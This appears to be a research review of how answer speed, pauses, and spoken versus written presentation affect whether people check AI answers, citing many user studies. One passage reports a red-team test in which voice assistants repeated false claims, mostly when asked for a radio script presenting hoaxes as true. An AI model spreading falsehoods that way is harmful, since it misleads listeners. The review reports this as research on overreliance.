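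All 11 people who asked four or more questions about the last pair chose correctly, but the model had given them correct answers throughout, so they hadn't caught a mistake. Users also had to change a question to have any chance of getting a different answer, because Spatharioti and colleagues had set the model to give the same response whenever it received the same question.

This experiment does not test latency. The model combined the measurements and did the arithmetic, while the search engine sent people to websites to read for themselves. Reading took time, but it also exposed people to other sources, so they did some checking as they worked. Slowing the model by ten seconds would have brought its users closer to the search engine's pace without giving them anything to compare its answer with.

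### Giving people a reason to ask again

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would prompt people to check. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), gives the details. All 120 participants used a tool based on GPT-3, an older model. For some, the tool highlighted a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. For another group, it also highlighted more probable numbers in green.

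On the choice where the model tended to be wrong, 26% of people answered correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting only, and 58% with both colors. Most people in the highlighted groups asked at least two questions about that choice, while most people without highlighting decided after one. The extra questions took some time.

People with highlighting also targeted their follow-up questions better. Among those who began by asking for the full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up on the previous, routine choice, and 15 of 31 did on the difficult one. Without highlighting, 2 of 19 did on each choice, even though all 19 had received a correct answer the first time and a wrong one the second. The groups' behavior differed significantly, but their ratings of the tool's reliability did not.

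Highlighting would probably improve accuracy less in ordinary use than it did in the study. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the difficult pair, so a second question was very likely to get accurate information. A real chatbot may repeat its error or make a different one, and it may assign high confidence to wrong numbers.

The experiment still shows that people will ask again when they have a reason to. None of these experiments varied highlighting and latency together, so it is unclear how many people would still have followed up if each new answer had taken 20 seconds.

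### How often people open the sources

Browsing records suggest that people rarely open the sources an AI cites. The Pew Research Center examined 68,879 Google searches, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. People clicked an ordinary search result in 15% of searches without an AI summary and 8% of searches with one. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of the searches that had one.

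The drop from 15% to 8% doesn't mean checking fell by half, because without a summary people often have to open a page to get any answer, so many of those clicks are not checks. Google also doesn't choose at random which searches get a summary. The 1% figure is closer to a rate of checking, though someone who clicks may just want to read more, and someone who doesn't may check elsewhere or already know the answer. Many searches end without a click anyway. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to a public website.

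Surveys give higher figures. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a 2026 Ipsos survey in the UK, conducted for a publishers' association, in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. This is compatible with the 1% because the survey counted people and Pew counted searches. A person who opens one source a month could honestly say that they click through. People may also overstate a habit that sounds responsible.

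In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) used software to record the pages that 308 US Chrome users visited. Among people who used chatbots, sessions with a chatbot and no search engine averaged about 6 websites, compared with 17 for sessions with only a search engine and 21 for sessions with both. People who rely on a chatbot alone seem to look at far fewer sources.

But a session could last for hours and include shopping, email and unrelated reading. Once Gholami and colleagues accounted for session length and differences between users, chatbot-only sessions no longer differed significantly from search-only ones. Sessions with both tools still involved about two more websites. People may use both when a task is complicated, so this doesn't show that chatbots make people explore more.

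The order in which people use the tools is slightly more informative, because someone checking a chatbot's answer with a search engine has to go from the chatbot to the search engine. When people switched tools and didn't go back, 40% of the switches were in that direction and 60% were in the other. The 40% includes people who had moved on to another question.

None of these figures come from comparing people who got fast answers with people who got slow ones, so they can't show whether latency affects checking. The experiments on slower software still suggest a risk in adding delays. If a designer adds ten seconds to every response, a user who asks for a source, rewords the question and tests a similar case has to wait another 30 seconds. Some users would use that time to think, but others would skip the questions. Delaying only the first answer would avoid the extra wait on follow-up questions,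 and an easily opened link to an independent source would let people check without waiting for the chatbot.

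## What do listeners infer from a pause before a spoken reply?

People judge a spoken answer partly by how long it takes to arrive. Most people would be more inclined to check the timetable if a friend paused for three seconds before saying that the last train leaves at 11:40. This is sensible because people tend to hesitate when unsure. Voice assistants now reply at conversational speed, so listeners may judge them the same way, even if the timing of a machine's reply has little to do with whether it is right.

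### How hesitation shows doubt

In 1993, Vicki Smith and Herbert Clark asked people general knowledge questions and measured their feeling of knowing, the sense that they know something even if the answer won't come to mind. People with a weaker feeling of knowing took longer to answer and used more fillers, such as "um" and "uh". The pattern reversed when people gave no answer. They said "I don't know" quickly if they had no idea and slowly if they felt they ought to know.

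Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, repeated the experiment and then played the responses to other people, who judged whether each speaker knew the answer. Listeners thought an answer less likely to reflect knowledge when it came after a longer delay or ended on a rising tone. When the speaker said "I don't know", a longer delay made listeners think the speaker was more likely to know the answer.

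A hesitant speaker may also sound unsure in other ways, so Brennan and Williams tested the effect of timing alone by editing recordings so that responses came after either one second or five. Listeners thought speakers knew more when they answered after one second than after five, but thought they knew less when they said "I don't know" after one second. Listeners also rated answers lower after a delay containing a filler, such as "um", than after a silent delay.

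The reversal suggests that listeners take a delay as a sign that the speaker is searching their memory, rather than simply thinking less of slow people. They seem to count the search against the speaker if an answer follows, and in the speaker's favor if the speaker then admits to not knowing.

Hesitation is only a rough guide to doubt, though. In one collection of recorded British speech, speakers used between 1.2 and 88.5 fillers per thousand words, so a stranger's "um" may reflect habit more than doubt. Speakers can also suppress fillers when they want to sound authoritative. The recorded inaugural addresses of US presidents from 1940 to 1996 contain none, but presidents prepare those speeches in advance.

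A pause can also show reluctance instead of doubt. In 2013, a Toronto council member asked the city's mayor, Rob Ford, whether he had bought illegal drugs in the past two years. Ford stayed silent for eight seconds before saying that he had. He presumably remembered but was reluctant to admit it.

### Pauses of about a second

Listeners also react to much shorter delays. In *Pause Length Predicts Cognitive State Attribution in Native and Non-Native Speakers*, Matzinger, Pleyer and colleagues played 100 Polish speakers short staged conversations in which replies came after either 0.2 seconds, a typical gap in conversation, or 1.2 seconds. When native speakers paused longer, listeners rated them as less knowledgeable and confident if they were answering factual questions, and as less willing if they were agreeing to a request.

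Some replies came from Chinese people speaking Polish with an accent. Planning a sentence takes longer in a foreign language, so listeners had a reason to excuse these speakers' pauses. They did excuse them after requests, when a long pause did not make the non-native speakers seem less willing. But after factual questions, listeners rated non-native speakers lower for pausing too. The University of Vienna's *New study* describes a repeat of the experiment with the languages swapped, in which 100 Chinese listeners showed the same pattern.

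People might treat machines like the non-native speakers. They may know that a voice assistant pauses because its connection is slow and still think it knows less.

Matzinger and colleagues suggest in *A Cross-Cultural Approach to Cognitive State Attribution based on Inter-turn Speech Pauses* that these reactions may have deep evolutionary roots. Evidence from two languages is weak support for that, and the strength of the reaction seems to vary. When Roberts and colleagues lengthened the silences in telephone conversations to as much as 1.2 seconds, English, Italian and Japanese listeners all thought the speakers were less willing, but the Italians were the least tolerant of the silences and the Japanese the most.

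The wording of the answers may also have affected listeners' judgments. In the scripts printed in *Pause Length and Differences in Cognitive State Attribution* (2023), every factual answer starts with "I think", as in "I think a sneeze is faster than a leopard." After a pause, "I think" may sound like real doubt rather than a habit of speech. The same pause might hurt listeners' impression of the speaker less if the answer left out "I think".

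A more serious doubt is whether results from isolated clips hold in full conversations. Henetz (2017), in *Don't hesitate! The length of inter-turn gaps influences observers' interactional attributions*, lengthened the gaps between questions and answers from real conversations. In three experiments, the longer gaps changed how listeners rated qualities such as the speakers' attentiveness and the awkwardness of the exchange. The effect depended on whether listeners expected a long gap, for example because the question required more thought. In a fourth experiment, listeners heard the questions and answers as part of the original conversation, and none of the effects appeared.

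Henetz asked about the interaction rather than what the speakers knew, but the result suggests that experiments with short clips may exaggerate how much people read into pauses. A single question to a voice assistant resembles a short clip, so the effect might persist there but fade in a longer conversation.

Fast replies can also make people seem closer to each other. Templeton and colleagues reported in 2022 that people felt more connected in conversations with shorter gaps. They also found that when they shortened the gaps in a recording, outside listeners thought the speakers were more connected. A quick voice assistant may therefore seem more attentive or likeable, though not necessarily more accurate.

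### Virtual characters that wait up to 6.5 seconds

*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) tested delay in open-ended spoken conversations with a machine. Fifty-four people talked to nine characters in virtual reality while returning a shirt to a store, checking in to a hotel and visiting a museum. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model Meta released in 2024, wrote the replies, and a synthetic voice spoke them.

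Each character waited 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds before answering. During the wait, some characters did nothing, while others had a loading icon above their heads and made a processing sound. The rest made a thinking gesture, such as touching their chin, and said something like "Hmm, let's see". Every participant met all nine combinations of delay and filler.

When the characters did nothing during the wait, people rated those that took 6.5 seconds to reply as significantly less competent than those that took 1.5 seconds, and were less willing to talk to them again. People also felt less absorbed and more uncomfortable with the slower characters. At the end, each person named a favorite and a least favorite character. If delay had made no difference, each number in the table would be about 18.

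| Delay | Named as favorite | Named as least favorite |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 31 | 9 |
| 4 seconds | 12 | 12 |
| 6.5 seconds | 11 | 33 |

Maslych and colleagues conclude that delays above four seconds make the experience worse. But they tested only three delays, so the harm could begin anywhere between 1.5 and 6.5 seconds. Their shortest delay was also slow for human conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether an instant reply would have seemed even more competent.

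The competence rating is also hard to interpret because it came from a single statement, that the character was "reliable, competent, and interactive". A slow character is less interactive almost by definition, so people could have rated it lower without thinking it knew any less. Maslych and colleagues suggest that delay affects trust, but they didn't ask about trust directly.

The thinking gestures and spoken fillers made waits of 4 and 6.5 seconds seem shorter. The question asked how quickly the character began to respond "meaningfully", so this wasn't just because people counted "hmm" as the start of the answer. But at any given delay, the fillers didn't significantly change ratings of competence, willingness to talk again or anything else. The loading icon and sound had no significant effect even on how long the wait seemed, and two people thought the icon meant there was an error.

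In Brennan and Williams' experiment, a filler made speakers seem less likely to know the answer, but "hmm" didn't significantly lower the virtual receptionist's competence ratings. The tasks may explain the difference, because people have little reason to wonder how sure a receptionist is about an imaginary booking. The type of filler could also matter. Maslych and colleagues cite earlier research in which simple fillers made a robot seem less intelligent, but more elaborate ones, such as "let me think" with a gesture, did not.

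### Spoken progress updates in a car

Some requests take a voice assistant far longer than 6.5 seconds. For *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) had 45 people at a car company sit in a mock-up of a car and give an assistant multi-step tasks. One task was to find a contact's address in an email, plan a route there and add a charging stop if the battery would run low. The tasks took 26 or 45 seconds.

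One version of the assistant made a clicking sound, displayed a message that it was planning, and then stayed silent until it gave its full answer. The other spoke and displayed an update roughly every five seconds, for example that it had found the contact, and ended with a shorter answer. Both versions finished at the same time.

People thought the version with updates was much faster. On a seven-point scale, they rated its speed at 5.19 for the shorter tasks and 4.97 for the longer ones, compared with 4.10 and 3.62 for the silent version. They thought it was faster both when they were just sitting in the car and when they also had to keep a simulated car in its lane. The updates also reduced frustration.

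The effect on trust was smaller and less certain. Ratings rose by about 0.3 points out of seven, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.60. The updates differed from silence in both timing and content. Kirmayr and colleagues didn't test an assistant that only said "working on it" every five seconds, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the information in the updates.

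The study by Kirmayr and colleagues also can't show whether the extra trust was deserved, because they scripted the assistant's replies, gave people no mistakes to catch, and measured neither reliance nor verification. Updates could make verification easier, since a driver who hears that the assistant has picked the wrong contact can object before it plans the route. But regular updates might also reassure a driver who isn't listening closely, and so raise trust even when the assistant has picked the wrong contact.

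In interviews, participants said they would want detailed updates at first and fewer once the assistant had proved reliable. They would want more detail again if a request was ambiguous or the stakes were high, such as when the assistant handled emails. This suggests that some people would use the updates to monitor the assistant, although what people say they want is weak evidence of what they would do while driving.

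### Does a machine's pause reveal any doubt?

In a simple voice system, the delay probably carries very little information about certainty. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether it is producing a well-known fact or a guess, so uncertainty doesn't slow it down the way it slows a person. Before Maslych and colleagues added any delay, their system took 1.47 seconds to reply on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.23 seconds. This variation could easily have come from the length of the reply or the speed of the connection.

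The delay may be more informative when a model reasons before it speaks. Such models often reason for longer on hard questions, so a long wait could be a sign of difficulty. But the extra reasoning can also improve the answer, as it does for GPT-6 Astra at its slower settings. Similarly, an assistant that pauses to search the web may give a more reliable answer than one that replies from memory. A listener who took these pauses as signs of doubt would distrust some of the best answers, and might think an inaccurate system is more certain than an accurate one because it replies faster.

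When every answer comes at the same speed, listeners can't use hesitation to decide which answers to check. As a made-up example, suppose a person answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. They answer 60 promptly and get 57 of those right, then hesitate over the other 40 and get 23 right. A listener who checks only the 40 hesitant answers will find 17 of the 20 errors. Now suppose a voice assistant is equally accurate but answers everything after half a second. If the listener has no other clues and checks 40 answers at random, they will find eight errors on average.

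Human hesitation is probably less informative than in this example, and listeners can use other clues, such as how obscure the question is, so they may lose less. But they could also lose more, because half a second is quick for a person answering a hard question. Listeners might take the assistant's steady pace as a sign that it is sure of everything and check fewer than 40 answers.

Neither Maslych and colleagues nor Kirmayr and colleagues tested this. A researcher could test it by repeating Brennan and Williams' editing experiment with a synthetic voice, telling listeners that the speaker is an AI, and recording which answers they look up. If listeners ignore the timing because they know a machine is speaking, they lose a useful clue but avoid mistaking speed for certainty.

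Fillers restore the missing information only if they depend on how likely the answer is to be wrong. Maslych and colleagues' software chose fillers at random. If an assistant said "hmm" before a random 40 of its 100 answers, a listener who checked those 40 would again find about eight errors. The same problem applies to an assistant that says "let me check that" before every slow reply, whether or not it is checking anything.

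Maslych and colleagues recommend more neutral waiting signals where critical judgment matters, because people may scrutinize a system less if it seems human. Their experiment didn't test that advice, but it seems sensible for medical or legal questions. An assistant could also state its doubt in words. That would be clearer than a pause, whose cause listeners have to guess, but it would help only if the assistant expressed more doubt about answers that were more likely to be wrong.

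### Does faster speech persuade people?

How fast a voice speaks may matter too. In 1976, the psychologist Norman Miller and three colleagues played people recorded speeches at different speeds. People found a speech more persuasive at about 190 words a minute than at just over 100, and thought the faster speaker was more credible. The researchers argued that listeners take fast speech as a sign that the speaker knows the subject.

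Fast speech might also persuade people by leaving them less time to think of objections. Stephen Smith and David Shaffer tested this in 1991 with students who heard arguments for or against their own views. Faster speech made arguments they disagreed with more persuasive and arguments they agreed with less persuasive. If speed worked only by making the speaker seem competent, it should have helped both kinds of argument. The result makes more sense if fast speech also leaves listeners less time to think of further reasons for views they already hold.

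Both explanations could be partly right. Listeners who aren't paying much attention may go by how competent a speaker sounds, while those trying to evaluate an argument need time to do it. These experiments used human speakers who wanted to change opinions, so the results are only indirect evidence about an AI that answers factual questions. But if fast speech does interrupt thinking, a few seconds of pauses between an assistant's sentences would probably help listeners notice mistakes more than the same few seconds before its first word, when they have nothing to evaluate yet.

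## Are spoken answers checked less than written ones?

A reader who doubts a figure in a chatbot's answer can look back at it, while a listener has to remember it or ask again. Experiments suggest that people find information slightly more credible when they hear it than when they read it, and notice fewer of its errors. It is much less clear whether listeners also check it less, because few researchers have measured checking, and those who asked people about it found no difference.

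### Why speech is harder to check

A spoken answer is harder to recheck than a written one. If a 20-second answer mentions a drug dose near the start, a reader can find the dose again in a second or two, but a listener may have to replay the whole answer. Listeners also can't skim or compare two sentences side by side. Utz, in *Hearing or Reading*, gives the example of a text on appendicitis that listed the most common symptoms and then stated that about 80% of patients don't have them. People missed contradictions like this more often when a voice assistant read them aloud.

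The disadvantage of spoken answers probably grows with length. *Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people remembered more of a short paragraph when they heard it, but more of a long passage when they read it. A listener may remember a one-sentence answer about a train time almost as well as a reader would, but could remember much less of a two-minute explanation of a tax rule.

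Smart speakers also usually give one answer, whereas a search page offers several to compare. Smart speakers often don't name a source either. *Is Hearing Really Believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2024) cites a 2021 finding by Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos that most responses from Amazon's Alexa were of unknown origin. The lack of sources could matter, because *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a text chatbot showed sources, people relied less on its wrong answers and more on its right ones. But sources help only people who look at them, and Pew's browsing data suggest that few people click on them.

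Some of these problems come from the product rather than speech itself. A phone app can show a transcript with links while it talks, and a text chatbot also tends to give a single answer. To measure the effect of speech alone, an experiment has to keep everything else the same.

### Search results from a smart speaker

Gaiser and Utz tested a closely related question in two experiments, with 399 and 398 people living in Germany. Each person received answers to six questions, such as how many bones the human body has or what to do on meeting a wolf. Half of the answers contained false information, such as advice to feed the wolf. Some people read each answer as a single search result, and others heard a smart speaker's voice read the same text. Everyone rated how authentic, believable and accurate the information was on scales from 1 to 7.

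Listeners gave higher ratings than readers in both the first experiment (5.66 against 5.44) and the second (5.75 against 5.54). The effect was small each time (d of about 0.25).

In the paper's statistical models, speech raised the ratings of inaccurate answers by about 0.3 points and those of accurate answers by only about 0.1, which could be chance. In the first experiment, readers rated accurate answers 0.57 points higher than inaccurate ones, while listeners rated them 0.36 points higher. In the second, the gaps were 0.50 for readers and 0.31 for listeners. Listeners were therefore worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, at least in their ratings.

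But readers weren't good at spotting errors either. They rated the false answers about 5.2 out of 7 on average, well above the midpoint of the scale. Reading instead of listening would have helped people spot a few more errors, but they would still have believed most of them.

The results on missing sources are less consistent. In the first experiment, readers rated answers with no source (5.37) almost as low as answers from a disreputable one (5.30), while listeners rated answers with no source (5.79) about as high as answers from a reputable one (5.80). In the second experiment, neither listeners nor readers marked down answers without a source. People may not expect a smart speaker to name its sources, and so may not trust an answer less when it doesn't.

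### A chatbot that types its answer

Unlike a search result, a smart speaker uses sound and seems like a conversation partner. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, tried to separate these two differences in two experiments with 1,222 people in the UK. They preregistered both experiments, publishing their plans in advance. Some people read an online encyclopedia page. Others watched a recording of a chatbot typing out the same text, or a video of a smart speaker saying it. On half the topics, the text contained errors or contradicted itself. For example, it advised people to make loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed.

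In both experiments, people who heard the information from the voice found it more credible than people who read it on the encyclopedia page, and were worse at distinguishing accurate texts from inaccurate ones. In the first experiment, people who watched the typing chatbot distinguished the texts better than listeners did, and not significantly worse than people who read the page. In the second, they did worse than people who read the page and about as well as listeners. Naming the systems ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia, rather than leaving them unbranded, made no difference.

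Anderl and colleagues conclude that listening and conversation each make errors harder to notice. The evidence for conversation is weaker because its effect was statistically significant in only one of the two experiments. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* provides some outside support. It found that people rated false health texts as more credible when they appeared as a typed conversation with a language model than as an article.

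The typing chatbot's text also appeared gradually, while the encyclopedia page appeared all at once. Chen and colleagues found that visitors to a French chatbot site preferred text that appeared gradually, so this may have contributed to the chatbot's credibility. A chatbot that displayed its whole answer at once would have tested this.

Anderl and colleagues also asked people how easy the information was to process and how much they felt they were dealing with an intelligent being. The table gives the average ratings out of 7.

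| | Encyclopedia page | Typing chatbot | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of processing, first experiment | 5.97 | 5.95 | 5.61 |
| Ease of processing, second experiment | 5.90 | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Sense of an intelligent being, first experiment | 2.49 | 3.72 | 3.41 |
| Sense of an intelligent being, second experiment | 2.56 | 3.53 | 3.26 |

People found the voice the hardest to process, so if processing fluency explained the results, they should also have found it the least credible. A more likely explanation is that people felt they were dealing with an intelligent being. In conversation, people usually assume that the other person is trying to tell the truth, and they may extend this assumption to a machine that talks or types like a person. But Anderl and colleagues only measured these feelings and didn't vary them, so something else could have caused the difference. Listeners reported about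 as much mental effort as readers, which counts against the idea that listeners weren't trying.

People said that online encyclopedias were generally more trustworthy than chatbots or voice assistants, yet they found individual pieces of information more credible when they came from a chatbot or a voice assistant. Asking people whether they trust voice assistants could therefore miss this effect.

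### Speech with the text still on screen

Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested the effect of adding speech to text. They had 2,165 Americans ask what looked like a language model 20 prepared questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone saw the same scripted answers, apart from a few opening words, and some people also heard a synthetic voice read them.

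People who also heard the answers spoken rated them as more accurate, even though everyone could reread the text. The effect of speech therefore can't come only from listeners being unable to reread what was said. The effect was larger for health questions than for questions about medications and careers.

Hearing the voice had no significant overall effect on how trustworthy people found the system, how risky they thought a mistake would be, or whether they said they would check the answer with other sources. Someone who saw only the accuracy ratings might have concluded that speech makes people less careful.

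Still, Cohn and colleagues asked people whether they would check the answers but didn't give them the chance to do it. The experiment also didn't compare right answers with wrong ones, so it can't show whether the voice made errors harder to notice.

### Studies where voice makes no difference or helps

Other research has found weaker effects. Tessitore and colleagues had people work through story-based tasks with ChatGPT, by text or by speech, then answer nine questions about trust. Those who used speech expressed more trust in technological systems in general (p = 0.019), but did not differ significantly in how truthful they found ChatGPT or how much they doubted its accuracy. If speech had no effect and the nine questions were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would still be about 16%.

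Stokes and colleagues gave 218 people forecasts of the night's lowest temperature and asked them to decide whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 from a fictional budget, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $3,000. People made riskier decisions with spoken forecasts than with written ones, but didn't trust the spoken forecasts more. An earlier experiment by the same group had found more trust in speech. The voice slowed down for numbers and for words such as "possibly", which may have affected how people understood the uncertainty.

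Research on shopping is also divided. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes studies by Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav in which recommendations for products such as blenders and beer influenced people's choices more when heard than when read. But Voorveld and Araujo's *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion* reports an experiment with 180 people in which text on a phone screen was the most persuasive, and people worried most about security when the recommendation came from a smart speaker. Neither result is much evidence about whether people notice errors, because someone can be persuaded to try a beer without being any worse at noticing a false statement.

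Speech can even make people more alert to missing information. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, people judged how likely they were to eat at a restaurant after either hearing a conversation about it or seeing a Yelp-style display. When the restaurant's inspection grade was missing, listeners were more likely than readers to mention this when explaining their decision, especially if the conversation included a pause. An evasive reply is probably more noticeable than a gap in a table. But this alertness probably doesn't help people catch a falsehood that a voice assistant states smoothly, because nothing is missing.

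### Do listeners look things up less?

Anderl and colleagues asked participants at the end of each experiment whether they had looked anything up during it. About 7% said they had (44 of 600 in the first experiment and 50 of 716 in the second), and the share didn't differ significantly between the page, chatbot and voice conditions. This is the closest any of these experiments came to comparing how often listeners and readers check answers, and it gives no sign that listeners check less.

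This evidence is weak, though. Only around 15 people per group checked, so either experiment could easily have missed a fall in the checking rate from 7% to 4%. Participants also had little reason to look anything up, since they earned a fixed fee for rating facts about topics they hadn't chosen, and some who did may not have admitted it. Anderl and colleagues excluded participants who reported checking, so the credibility results describe only people who said they hadn't looked anything up.

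*Hearing is Believing?* (2026), an article by the German research institute IWM on Gaiser's doctoral thesis, reports that users rarely question what smart speakers tell them. That doesn't show that they question written answers more often. Participants in Spatharioti and colleagues' study didn't question a text chatbot's wrong measurements either.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment with a text chatbot, used a better measure of checking. A browser extension recorded whether the 199 participants looked elsewhere while answering questions with the chatbot, which was wrong half the time. They could search the web throughout, but they still relied on the chatbot's wrong answers. Whether someone checked depended largely on the person. Those who consulted another AI system got more questions right, but those who searched the web did not, perhaps because they did so mainly for questions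 they found hard. People also agreed more with the chatbot's wrong answers when its conversational style was warm. Synthetic voices often sound warm too, so the experiment would be worth repeating with spoken answers.

How much listeners need to check also depends on how often voice assistants are wrong. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three assistants for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They put 20 false claims to each assistant, wording each one three ways. Gemini Live repeated the falsehood in 14 of 60 attempts, ChatGPT Voice in 13 and Alexa+ in none. Most failures came when the testers asked for a radio script that presented the claim as true. With neutral questions, ChatGPT and Gemini each failed on about 5% of the claims, or one in 20, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading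 falsehoods*.

So someone who asks in good faith would rarely find these assistants repeating a well-known hoax. People who check and almost never find a mistake may stop checking. But hoaxes are an unusual test, because fact-checkers have already written about them. The error rate could be higher for an obscure question about a local bus route or a rare illness.

### How blind people check what they hear

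Blind people have more experience than most with spoken answers that they can't check by looking. Many use apps such as Be My AI, which describes photos and answers questions about them. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in the US about how they deal with these apps' mistakes.

Participants often tested an app on things they already knew. One used Be My AI in a familiar bar and noticed that it named brands the bar didn't sell. Others relied on touch and sound, for example shaking a can to tell beans from corn. Another participant asked Be My AI for an office phone's extension number, then called the number to see whether the phone would ring, but the call went to the school counselor.

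They also asked sighted people, deliberately when the stakes were high and in passing when they were low. Some compared two apps or devices, but this didn't always settle the question. One person couldn't tell whether an object in their photo of a room was a clock or a hat, because the apps disagreed.

Participants didn't check everything. When an app read a web address as ending in "dot corn", they knew it meant "dot com" and moved on. Several avoided using AI for tasks where mistakes were likely and hard to detect, such as looking for stains on clothes. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 11 blind people who contributed 418 interactions with Be My AI. These users checked more when the stakes were high and less when the app was reading text aloud.

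Checking an answer can take blind people much longer than sighted people. If a chatbot says to click a button that doesn't exist, a sighted user can often see the mistake at once. Participants in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) explained that blind users have to go through the interface with a screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud, before they can be sure. *More Than Just Access* (2026) adds that people often turn to AI when they have no other way to get the information, and so can't check it. A few seconds of latency make little difference to them.

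Some newer tools let blind users use touch to check what an AI tells them. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026) presents a map that people explore with a finger on a laptop's trackpad while asking a voice assistant about it. When the assistant said that one place was north of another, the 14 participants could feel whether it was. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes an earlier system, ImageExplorer, that let blind people explore pictures by touch. Its users became more skeptical of AI errors than people who heard only captions.

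These accounts suggest that listening doesn't in itself make people uncritical. Screen readers can repeat a sentence on request, so many blind users can hear an answer again, but they often lack independent evidence about whether it is true. A sighted driver talking to a car's assistant is in a similar position, but usually has much less practice at catching mistakes.

Interviews probably overstate how well people catch errors, because people can't describe errors they didn't notice. Liu and colleagues cite research in which blind people who believed an object recognizer's output were almost as certain when it was wrong as when it was right. Alharbi and colleagues also interviewed only regular users, and people who gave up on these apps after a bad mistake might have answered differently.

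### The missing experiment on speed and voice

No experiment seems to have varied response latency in both text and speech. Cohn and colleagues used the same two-second wait for everyone. Tan and colleagues varied latency only in text, and Maslych and colleagues only in speech. The restaurant study added a pause to a spoken conversation, but a pause has no obvious equivalent in a static display. Anyone who argues that instant spoken answers escape scrutiny is therefore combining separate findings about speed and voice, and assuming that the effects add up.

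Findings about response speed in text may not apply to speech. Two seconds is quick for a text chatbot but long for a pause in conversation, so latency could matter more in speech. It could also have the opposite effect, since Tan and colleagues' participants found slower text more thoughtful, while listeners tend to hear a pause as doubt. Or people may already find a voice so credible that a faster answer doesn't make it more so.

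Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to receive answers by text or voice, after either half a second or five seconds. All participants would get the same answers, some of them wrong, and earn money for each question they got right. They could look things up in a web browser while software recorded their searches, as in *The Decision to Verify*. The researchers would also record which answers participants followed, and ask for trust ratings only at the end so that the questions didn't prompt anyone to check.

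Suppose people checked 30% of slow text answers, 26% of fast text answers and 24% of slow spoken answers. If speed lowered checking by the same four percentage points in speech as in text, people would check 20% of fast spoken answers. A rate well below 20% would mean that speed reduces checking more in speech than in text, and a rate of 24% would mean that speed doesn't affect checking in speech.

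With one question per person and a checking rate of around 25%, such an experiment would need about 3,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-percentage-point effect of speed or voice. It would need nearly 15,000 to have the same chance of detecting a four-percentage-point difference between the effect of speed in text and its effect in speech. Asking each person several questions would reduce these numbers, though not proportionally, because some people check nearly everything and others almost nothing.

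Two more groups would help to explain the result. One would hear the voice with a transcript that stays on screen, to show how much being able to reread the words matters. The other would see text appear at the speed of speech, to separate the effect of the wait before an answer from the effect of the speed at which it appears. Even then, the results would apply mainly to people sitting at a computer. Someone who asks a question while driving or cooking may leave the answer unchecked because their hands are busy, however long the assistant takes to reply.

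## Does making people wait reduce overreliance on AI?

If people accept wrong answers because they see them before thinking about the question, a designer could delay the answers. Someone who waits ten seconds for a chatbot to solve a math problem might use the time to solve it themselves. If the two answers differ, they know at least one is wrong and have a reason to look again, whereas someone who sees the chatbot's answer at once may never notice a conflict.

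Designers can slow people down before or after they see the AI's answer. A pre-answer wait delays the answer, which gives people time to think about the question, though they may not use it that way. A first-guess step hides the answer until people commit to their own, although they can still guess carelessly. A post-answer pause shows the answer but makes people wait before acting on it. They can use that time to examine the answer, but the answer may already have influenced how they see the question. Psychologists call this influence anchoring, because people start from the suggested answer and adjust too little away from it.

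All of these can serve as cognitive forcing functions, steps that make people think before they can accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to catch errors of reasoning. According to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), diagnostic errors very often come from biases and from putting information together badly, not from a lack of knowledge. A pause might help with such errors.

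### Slow algorithms and visual judgments

*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) tested a wait with no other forcing step. In online and in-person experiments, people made simple visual judgments with advice from an algorithm. Some people got the advice quickly and others slowly, and the researchers measured how much it influenced their judgments.

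*Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) reports that people followed good algorithms more and bad algorithms somewhat less when the algorithms were slower. Neither general distrust nor the effort heuristic can explain this, because each would have shifted reliance on both kinds of algorithm in the same direction. The wait apparently helped people judge which advice deserved attention.

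The improvement may not carry over fully to chatbots. People can get a sense of a bad algorithm's quality over several judgments because it gives bad advice repeatedly, but a chatbot user has to spot an occasional wrong answer from a system that is usually right. Judging by the word "somewhat", slowness also seems to have done less to stop people from following bad advice than to make them follow good advice.

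In interviews after the in-person experiment, people told Park that they often used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's. Few of the people who waited for Tan and colleagues' chatbot did anything similar. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Someone looking at a picture can start estimating immediately, while someone who has asked a chatbot to write a slogan has handed the work over and may see nothing to do until the slogan arrives.

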